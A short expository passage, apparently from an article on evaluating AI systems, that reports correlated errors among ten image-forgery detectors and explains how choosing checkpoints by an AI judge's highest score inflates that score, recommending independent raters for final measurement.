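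The image detectors that Yu and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. If the ten visual detectors had made independent mistakes, all ten would have missed about 23 of the 600 fakes, but all ten missed 94. Two general-purpose models still caught many of those 94, though a smaller share than they caught overall. Gemini caught 48% of them, compared with 60% of all the fakes, and Kimi K3 caught 34%, compared with 57%. These figures are for image detection, so they can't be applied directly to reward models.

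An independent judge also loses some of its independence each time developers act on its results. Suppose they compare ten equally good checkpoints and keep the one the judge scores highest. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, then on average the winner's score will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error. Ye and colleagues chose checkpoints by GPT-4o score, which carries this risk. A developer who wants an unbiased final measurement needs raters and prompts that had no role in choosing the policy.
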